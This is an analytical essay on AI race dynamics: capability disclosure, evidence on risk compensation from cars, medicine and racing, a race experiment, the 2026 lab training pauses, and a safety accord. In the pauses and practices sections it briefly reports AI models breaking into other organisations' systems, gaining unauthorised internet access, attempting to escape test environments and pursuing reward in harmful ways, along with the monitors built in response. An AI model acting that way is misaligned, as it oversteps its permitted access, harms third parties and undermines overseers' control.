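A developer can reveal how capable its systems are without explaining how it built them. This would help a government decide which systems need tighter control, but it could also make rivals less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study this by adding luck to the Armstrong model. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, the first of two states wins with probability

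e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 55% of the time when m is 2 and 88% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the better performance always wins, as in the original model.

Revealing capabilities then has two opposite effects. The limiting case shows both of them most simply, here with enmity at 0.9:

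| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 47% | 11% |

A state that knows only its own capability chooses the same level of safety however capable its rival is. If it learns that its rival is close behind, it cuts its precautions to stay ahead, but if the rival is far behind, it can be careful without losing its lead.

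Which effect is larger on average depends on how decisive the race is. In one example, with the same enmity and with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.44, revealing capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, and this changes its behaviour most when it knows the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures. If so, revealing capabilities could make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end.

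They illustrate these effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. Public information might have prevented some of the rush, but the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it learned this.

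The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shows the opposite effect. It revealed that the Soviet Union was further along than American leaders had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a repeatedly delayed satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but three or four chosen examples can't show which is more common.

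States in this model choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements. Information is more useful when rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms may keep to a safe pace because each expects that cheating would make the other race. If firms can hide their internal models until deployment, one that cheats gains a lead before its rival finds out. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of capabilities progress, and firms deploy each model six months after building it. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

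The longer firms can hide their models from each other, the more tempting it is to break an agreement to develop at a safe pace. When the danger is low enough, the firms race however quickly they learn about each other's models. When it is moderate, the agreement collapses if learning takes too long. When it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to track models before deployment.

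The conflict between oversight and careful deployment therefore depends largely on who learns what, and on whether rivals have an agreement to enforce. Evaluators could give governments full details of each company's systems but tell competitors only whether everyone was keeping to the agreed pace. Cheating would then be harder to hide, and competitors would not be told when two companies were nearly level. But evaluators and governments would have information that nobody else had, so courts or legislatures would need some way to check how they used it.

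## Evidence on how much of a safety gain is offset

Researchers have studied risk compensation for half a century, mostly in driving, motor racing and medicine. Their estimates of how much of a safety gain is offset range from almost none to all of it, so both sides of the argument about AI can cite supporting studies.

How easily behaviour can cancel a safety gain depends partly on how good the safety measure is. Suppose a measure cuts the harm from each exposure to danger by a fraction g, and people respond by increasing their exposure by a fraction r. Total harm is then (1 − g)(1 + r) times what it was before, which gives

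offset rate = r(1 − g)/g

If a measure cuts the harm from each exposure by 10%, an 11% rise in exposure cancels the gain. Exposure has to double to cancel a 50% cut and grow tenfold to cancel a 90% cut.

### Cars

In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features in new cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of road deaths with his estimate of how many there would have been without these rules. He found no benefit, which is an offset rate of about 100%. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed.

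Later researchers mostly found much less offsetting than Peltzman had. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other studies in which belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but concluded that the engineering benefits "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016), Peltzman called his own paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still thinks every regulation causes some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics dispute only its size.

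Seat-belt laws provide a better test because American states introduced them at different times. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die, since a driver's belt can't protect them. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths among people inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

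Cohen and Einav also explained why some earlier researchers had found an offset. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so high belt use can coincide with many deaths even if belts make nobody careless. When Cohen and Einav counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, the apparent offset disappeared. This pattern had misled researchers including Garbacz, who rejected the offset theory in 1985 but accepted it in later work.

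Seat belts did save fewer lives than the government expected. It estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates imply 1,500 to 3,000. If more careless driving explains the whole gap, the offset rate is between 46% and 73%. But driving would have to become roughly 7–12% deadlier to produce that gap, and pedestrian deaths should rise by a similar percentage.

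Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, looked for such a rise in deaths outside cars using data up to 2019. The strictest laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, raise belt use by about 22 percentage points, which matches the government's estimate. After states adopted these laws, deaths outside cars changed little and, if anything, fell slightly. A more likely explanation for the gap is that cautious people are quicker to obey the law, and belts save fewer lives among people who seldom crash.

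When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, however, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states made an existing law stricter. But the benefit to people inside cars did not fade as drivers got used to belts: deaths inside cars fell by about 5% in the first year of a strict law and by about 8% after four years or more. This counts against Trammell's suggestion that researchers miss compensation because it takes years to appear, although belt use may also have kept rising.

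In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) write that many safety researchers still overlook the problem. Crash tests and police reports suggest that seat belts cut the risk of death by 40–60%, while studies of whole states suggest around 10%. Maheshri and Winston attribute the difference partly to offsetting behaviour and partly to careful drivers being more likely to wear belts. They are right that police reports leave out drivers who avoided a crash, but their comparison appears to mix two kinds of estimate. Cohen and Einav found that a 1% increase in belt use reduces deaths inside cars by 0.13%, which does not mean that wearing a belt reduces the risk by 13%. They also estimate that each percentage-point increase in belt use saves 136 lives, which implies that deaths would fall by roughly 30% if belt use rose from zero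 to 100%.

The best evidence for a large offset on ordinary roads concerns antilock brakes. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

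For airbags, this evidence is weak. Only 32 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, and about a fifth of the cars had airbags. Early engineering estimates suggested that airbags would cut injuries by 20%, which in this sample would mean one or two fewer, too few to detect. Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so if they had made people drive recklessly, collisions should have become more common. Antilock brakes should prevent collisions, and the sample contained more than 600 collisions, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence in their case. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also gave antilock brakes as an example, saying that drivers are thought to have followed other cars more closely. Drivers can feel the difference better brakes make every time they slow down but get no such reminder of an airbag, which may be why they respond more to brakes.

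### Medicine, and the case against the whole idea

Medical researchers can run randomised trials, which avoid the problem of careful people choosing more protection. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, cite pooled trials of drugs that people take to avoid catching HIV. If the drugs made users less careful about sex, other sexually transmitted infections should have increased. Among people assigned to the drugs, syphilis was 8% more common, gonorrhoea 7% more common and chlamydia 3% less common, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In two trials that counted bacterial infections together, the rate was 14% higher, with a margin of error from 3% lower to 34% higher.

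Even the top of that range would leave most of the benefit intact. If a drug halves the risk of HIV from each exposure, and other infections roughly track exposure, a 34% rise in those infections means that 34% of the drug's benefit is offset.

These trials may understate compensation because some compared the drug with a placebo, and people who don't know which one they are taking have no reason to behave differently from the other group. An earlier review of observational studies did find compensation. Mantzari and colleagues put more trust in the trials, because people who choose to take a drug may differ from those who don't. But people who choose it also know they are protected, so some of the compensation in the observational studies could be real.

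Mantzari and colleagues report similar results for other health measures. In six trials covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents, people who wore masks washed their hands at least as often as people who didn't. Systematic reviews found little or no sign of compensation among people who wore cycling or skiing helmets, or among men circumcised to prevent HIV. People vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, were less likely than unvaccinated people to have unprotected sex.

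Mantzari and colleagues conclude that the idea of risk compensation threatens public health more than risk compensation itself does, because opponents of safety measures can use it to delay measures that work. Even the World Health Organization warned early in the pandemic that masks could create a "false sense of security". Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger* makes the same complaint and notes that critics raised such fears about the contraceptive pill. Pluralistic's *Risk compensation considered harmful* claims that studies showing a widespread effect have all failed to replicate, and blames the idea for the repeal of many motorcycle helmet laws.

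These criticisms are fair when applied to Peltzman's original estimate, and past needless warnings are a reason to demand good evidence before opposing a safety measure. But nearly all of these findings are compatible with a small offset. Mantzari and colleagues accept that some people may offset part of a benefit, and object mainly to the claim that whole populations offset enough to cancel it.

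### Whether contests make the offset larger

Motor racing provides some evidence of risk compensation. It can also be used to test Trammell's prediction that people offset more of a safety gain when taking risks helps them win.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. Similar cars race on the same tracks every year, so accidents are far easier to compare than on public roads. According to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), they examined 21 years of race reports and found that as cars became safer, accidents increased but injuries fell.

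Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports a main estimate that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If this means 2% more accidents, each 10% less likely to injure the driver, then injuries still fall by about 8%, and roughly 18% of the safety gain is offset.

*Rubbin' is Racin'*, a paper by the economists Pope and Tollison, examines a later NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear a device protecting the head and neck. It reports more accidents on the track and greater danger to spectators and pit crews, according to the abstract reproduced in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). Econlib adds that the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, so they lost very little of their own safety gain to the additional accidents. But the device doesn't protect pit crews, who were exposed to those accidents too.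 A safety measure can therefore have a low offset rate for the people it protects and still make others less safe.

The offset may have been much larger in Formula One. In *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Potter (2011) estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

| Safety measure | Source | Approximate offset rate |
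|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules of the 1960s | Peltzman | 100%, though later researchers found much less |
| Seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues | Little or none in most estimates |
| Antilock brakes | Winston and colleagues | Possibly close to 100% |
| HIV prevention drugs | Mantzari and colleagues | No significant offset; up to about a third if the drug halves the risk |
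| Safer NASCAR cars | Sobel and Nesbit | 18% |
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | Potter | 100% |

The racing results somewhat support Trammell's prediction, since both offsets are larger than the one for seat belts. But antilock brakes may also have had a large offset on ordinary roads, where drivers aren't competing. Racing data can also reveal effects that other data would miss, so the NASCAR studies are strong evidence that drivers compensate, but not that they compensate a lot.

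None of these studies found an offset clearly above 100%, the result that Trammell's simplest model predicts for a developer that values life without AI. One reason may be that better protection removes only part of the penalty for a crash. A racing driver who crashes usually loses the race even if he is unhurt, so he still has reason to avoid crashing.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Two decisions by Anthropic are the nearest parallel in AI. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, giving access to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

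A developer held back a dangerous system, then added a safeguard and gave a similar system to far more people. This could be risk compensation, but it could also be the proper use of a safeguard, since developers usually build safeguards to make useful products safe enough to release.

The safeguards presumably made Fable 5 safer than the same model with general access and no safeguards, but the risk may still be higher than if Anthropic had kept the model restricted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users with restricted access make ten serious attempts at misuse a year and five succeed. Safeguards that stop 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would reduce the expected number of successes to one every two years. If general release then raises the number of attempts to 100 a year, the number of successes returns to five and the offset rate is 100%. With 1,000 attempts, 50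 succeed, ten times as many as before the safeguards.

Exposure to risk can grow much more with AI than with cars. People can spend only so many hours driving, so even reckless drivers are unlikely to increase their exposure tenfold, whereas a general release can multiply a model's users by much more than that in a day. A safeguard that removes 90% of the danger from each use would greatly improve road safety, but it might not be enough to justify releasing a dangerous model to everyone.

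Sending requests to a weaker model also differs from a seat belt in that it withholds expert hacking help from some users rather than making that help less dangerous. If the safeguards detect nearly every dangerous request, they work much like the limit on capability that Trammell recommends combining with safety work. The remaining danger comes from requests they miss and kinds of harm they don't cover. The safeguards may also block legitimate security work.

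Classifying the decision requires knowing what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. If commercial pressure would have led to a general release in June anyway, the release offset none of the safety gain. If Anthropic would have kept the model restricted for another year, the safeguards caused the wider release, and the size of the offset depends on how much misuse followed.

It would also help to know when Anthropic set its standard for release, because the dates of the two releases don't show whether it kept to an earlier standard or lowered it. A company that decides in April which safeguards a public model needs, and releases the model once they pass the agreed tests, is using safeguards as intended. A company that has only a partial safeguard, and lowers its standard because the model now feels safe, is taking a further risk.

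Releasing Fable 5 may have been worth some additional misuse, even if it was a case of risk compensation, because wider access also helps people who defend computer systems. Defenders outside the selected organisations gained nothing from Mythos Preview until others repaired the software they used. A full assessment would count the attacks that Fable 5 helped to prevent as well as those it made easier.

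### The older dispute over training on human feedback

People in AI safety had a related argument a few years earlier about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method safety researchers had helped develop. After ChatGPT's success, some critics complained that the method had made chatbots good enough to sell and so accelerated the whole industry.

Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, replied in 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI progress was small. He argued that companies could have made their models nearly as useful by training them to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted human feedback eventually even if safety researchers had avoided it. He also thought that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

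Most of this dispute was about usefulness, not risk compensation. Trammell suggested more narrowly that the method may have reassured some labs, but one objection was that labs were showing little restraint in 2024.

That objection is weaker now that at least one leading developer has held back a model, Mythos Preview, because of the danger. Such a developer could become less cautious when safeguards improve.

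### What researchers could measure

Measuring the offset would require records of a company's release decisions and serious incidents before and after it adopts a safeguard. Suppose a company's models cause 20 serious incidents a year, and a new safeguard cuts the rate per user by three quarters. With the same models and number of users, there would be five incidents a year. If the company triples its number of users and there are 15, incidents have fallen by five instead of 15, so 67% of the safety gain has been offset. The same calculation could include changes in capability if researchers recorded what each model could do, who had access to it and when.

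Researchers could use the methods of the seat-belt studies to separate the effect of an AI safeguard from other changes. AI companies adopt safeguards at different times and for different dangers, much as states adopted belt laws in different years. If a company improves its safeguards against hacking but not against biological misuse, researchers could check whether it becomes more willing to release models with strong hacking skills than models with dangerous biological knowledge. They could also measure harms that the new safeguard can't prevent, the equivalent of pedestrian deaths in the seat-belt studies. If hacking safeguards make a company less cautious in general, those other harms should increase.

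Incident counts would be hard to interpret. A company that improves its monitoring will discover more misuse even if less occurs, so researchers would also need reports from victims or outside investigators. Serious incidents may be too rare to reveal a moderate effect, as injuries were in the Washington study, and a count of ordinary incidents is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

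The hardest thing to observe is what a company would have done without the safeguard. Companies could make this easier by writing down, before testing a new safeguard, which models they would release if it worked and which if it failed. Outside auditors could then compare those plans with the decisions that followed.

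## Evidence on how rivals respond to restraint

When a company keeps its precautions in place, its rivals could copy them, ignore them, or use the time it loses to get ahead. People who worry about displacement expect rivals to get ahead, while Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals copying the precautions. The most direct evidence comes from an online experiment and a few real decisions, most of them from the second half of 2026.

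### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and also paid slightly more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

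Playing Unsafe put only the player's own winnings at risk. A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unlike the Armstrong and Gan models, the game had no shared disaster, so the only reason to fear a careless rival was that the rival might win.

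Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and people in it played Unsafe somewhat more often.

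The payoffs may help to explain why the higher risk made no difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. The table compares this with two other ways of playing:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe, from round 2 | Average points each if both always play Unsafe | Average points for playing Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe |
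|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe do far worse than two who always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize instead of half, at a small risk. The game therefore rewards choosing Unsafe occasionally in every group.

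Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's previous move. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of Unsafe play in the next round by 1.8 to 1.9. Someone with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after their rival's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

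The same figures imply that Safe choices can spread too, although the player who makes them can still lose the race. If that person's rival always plays Safe, the person chooses Unsafe 50% of the time instead of 65%. Over nine rounds, however, the person takes about eleven steps to the rival's nine and wins the prize. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down somewhat when one lab does, but they still finish long before it.

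The size of the effect depends on the analysis. When the researchers allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that someone who had just played Safe would play Unsafe next by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This analysis could understate the effect, because if one player's early choices influence how both play for the rest of the race, it counts that influence as part of the pair's general level. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading any of these figures as the causal effect of a single move.

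The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

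Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players either make the same choice throughout or copy their rival's last move after a fixed opening. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only stable strategy of the four was to open with Safe and then copy. At 10% or 60%, the stable strategies were to play Unsafe throughout, or to open with Unsafe and then copy. Copying therefore sustains caution only if both players open with Safe, and in this model they do so only when playing Unsafe is very dangerous to themselves. The version of the model that best fits the data includes a lot of random behaviour, so the fit only weakly supports this explanation.

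AI companies differ from these players in ways that could make them either less or more likely to copy a rival. The players saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a company may not learn for months that a competitor has skipped a test. The risk of a shared disaster could make companies more careful, since they have more to lose. It could also make them quicker to copy a careless rival, because one company's precautions achieve less if another is likely to cause the disaster anyway.

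### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two slowdowns in the second half of 2026:

| Announced | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test |
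| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, until at least January | No particular incident, according to the company |

The first two may have been independent, even though Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies had recently had incidents with their own models, which would have given each a reason to stop whatever the other did. The order of the announcements also doesn't establish which company stopped first.

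Pressure from employees may have been another shared cause. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. According to Nolan, some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the pauses.

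A careful company is less likely to be the only one that slows down when its rivals share its alarm, but this is little evidence of how rivals would respond if it slowed down without that shared alarm.

OpenAI's September pause is a better test, because the incident behind it was OpenAI's own. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that the decision came hours after a September 25 disclosure about the agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. OpenAI later said the pause began on September 20. If it did, rivals had no public announcement to respond to for most of the first week. Companies don't usually publish their training schedules, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a competitor used the eleven days to gain ground.

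Rivals would not have gained much by ignoring these pauses. By Gan's formula, if one of three equally able labs loses eleven days, its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33.3% to 32.7%. A six-week delay lowers it to about 31%. Companies lose little from pauses this short even if their rivals don't pause, so the pauses are weak evidence about what would happen in a slowdown of a year or more.

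Anthropic's November decision to delay training its latest AI model comes closest to restraint without an alarm. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which Amodei said was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. That money makes a delay easier to afford, but the new shareholders may dislike one.

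Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier", during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, it would do this research without its newest model for eight weeks of that year. The wait would slow Anthropic's work more if new models greatly sped up research, which is also when the wait would matter most.

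OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that called for shared safety standards and for adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz describes no matching delay at OpenAI, but a company might need weeks to rearrange its training plans, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI ignored Anthropic's example. It would be much better evidence of copying if a rival with no recent incident of its own postponed a training run and cited Anthropic's decision as a reason.

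Public support for a slowdown spreads among AI labs faster than actual slowdowns do. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, even if it meant less growth. Endorsing a slowdown carries little risk until a lab has to act on it, and the risk is lowest when competitors endorse it too. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. If that is right, companies will copy restraint as long as it does little harm to their business.

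Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Predictability would matter to rivals as well as to the public. Players in the experiment could match a Safe move because they saw it immediately, but companies cannot match a rival's pause while it is happening if they learn of it only afterwards.

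### Practices that spread, in both directions

Some safety practices are easier to copy than a pause because they cause less delay. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Both companies also asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review what had gone wrong.

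These measures are similar partly because the companies had similar problems, so they may have arrived at them without either copying the other. Both companies traced the incidents to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may find harmful ways to earn it. Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the incidents.

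Disclosure of incidents also spread. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and testing incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Meta. A company may look uniquely careless if it alone reports a failure, but this risk falls once competitors have reported similar ones. Disclosure could therefore sustain itself after a few companies have started it. It also makes other restraint easier to copy, because rivals learn what went wrong and what the company did about it.

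Safety frameworks are an older example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and Meta published one in February 2025. Governments helped by holding a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Some of the later frameworks therefore fulfilled a shared promise and were not simply imitations of Anthropic's.

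But companies have also made their caution depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its own unconditional promise.

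Such provisions resemble the copying strategies in the experiment. They protect a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but they also let one company's lapse lower standards at several others. They can also raise standards, since Google DeepMind's wording implies that it would be more willing to adopt safeguards that others had adopted. OpenAI's conditions slow the spread of lower standards, because a rumour about a competitor is not enough to trigger the provision. But they leave OpenAI to judge its rival's safeguards, when it has a commercial interest in finding them inadequate.

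Rivals in the same country can also make opposite choices about the same danger. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Zhipu released an open-weight model with comparable hacking skills, while Moonshot deliberately weakened those skills in its own model. Neither company is known to have been reacting to Anthropic.

### An accord without a speed limit

Many companies would have to copy a practice voluntarily before it became an industry standard. An agreement could get there sooner and bring in companies that would not have copied it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of safety controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier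 models:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure problems are fixed |

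The companies also agreed to make sure their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Who signed may matter as much as the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic already had monitoring tools and an outside reviewer, but xAI, which has low grades on the AI Safety Index, probably has much more to change. The regular meetings could also help good practices spread, because engineers can copy a safeguard more easily once its designers explain it.

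The accord creates no new regulation, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given the companies deadlines. According to Reuters, they have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals and the public may know that an audit took place but not what it found.

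The accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not change the racing hurdle in Gan's model. The signatories mention the possibility of turning the four layers into law. This would make the audits compulsory but would not change the incentive to race.

A voluntary promise to slow down would not solve the problem either. Suppose all three labs in Gan's model promised to keep to the pace that is best for them as a group. At that pace, one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% reduction a racing lab requires. Each lab would therefore gain by breaking the promise, especially if it could do so secretly. In the experiment, people who faced a similar temptation and could not make binding promises played Unsafe more than half the time.

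Gan's conclusion depends on labs caring only about survival and the value of their business. The labs in his model also choose one pace for the whole race, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Real companies can, and they may also value their reputation, their employees' approval or safety for its own sake. That could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted short pauses, which labs in the model have no reason to take. The accord could strengthen those motives if audits exposed companies that fell short, but it would need to publish more for that to happen.

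Amodei's legislative proposals go further. Ortutay reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. That last rule would limit the speed of every company it covered, so a company would no longer have to guess whether those rivals would copy its restraint. Developers the law didn't cover could still choose not to.

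### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that tried to set a common pace by themselves could face legal challenges under competition law. On September 18, 2026, six days after the labs endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

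American antitrust law generally distinguishes between agreeing with a rival and responding to one. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI independently decides to do the same, the similarity alone isn't an illegal agreement, but a mutual promise to delay may be. The law therefore permits the kind of copying seen in the experiment, but it could discourage the mutual promises that would make copying reliable. In the case, the plaintiffs treat the companies' public statements as evidence of such a promise, while the companies can argue that each was stating its own view.

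An agreement about safety is not automatically illegal. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that places qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", in which courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A slower pace would delay better products, even if it freed computing power to serve customers with existing ones. His model can't compare these two effects because it doesn't include prices or demand.

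The distinction is hardest to apply to the pace of research. A rule that companies must test a model for dangerous biological knowledge looks like a safety standard, but a rule that nobody may release a better model before June looks much more like a limit on output, even if its purpose is safety. The accord may have avoided the second kind of rule by not regulating the pace of research, though Gan notes that its regular meetings to set standards could still raise antitrust concerns.

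Companies disagree about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer to share test results or agree on standards. It would be less useful for a long joint slowdown, because a company might still fear that a court would disagree with the regulator.

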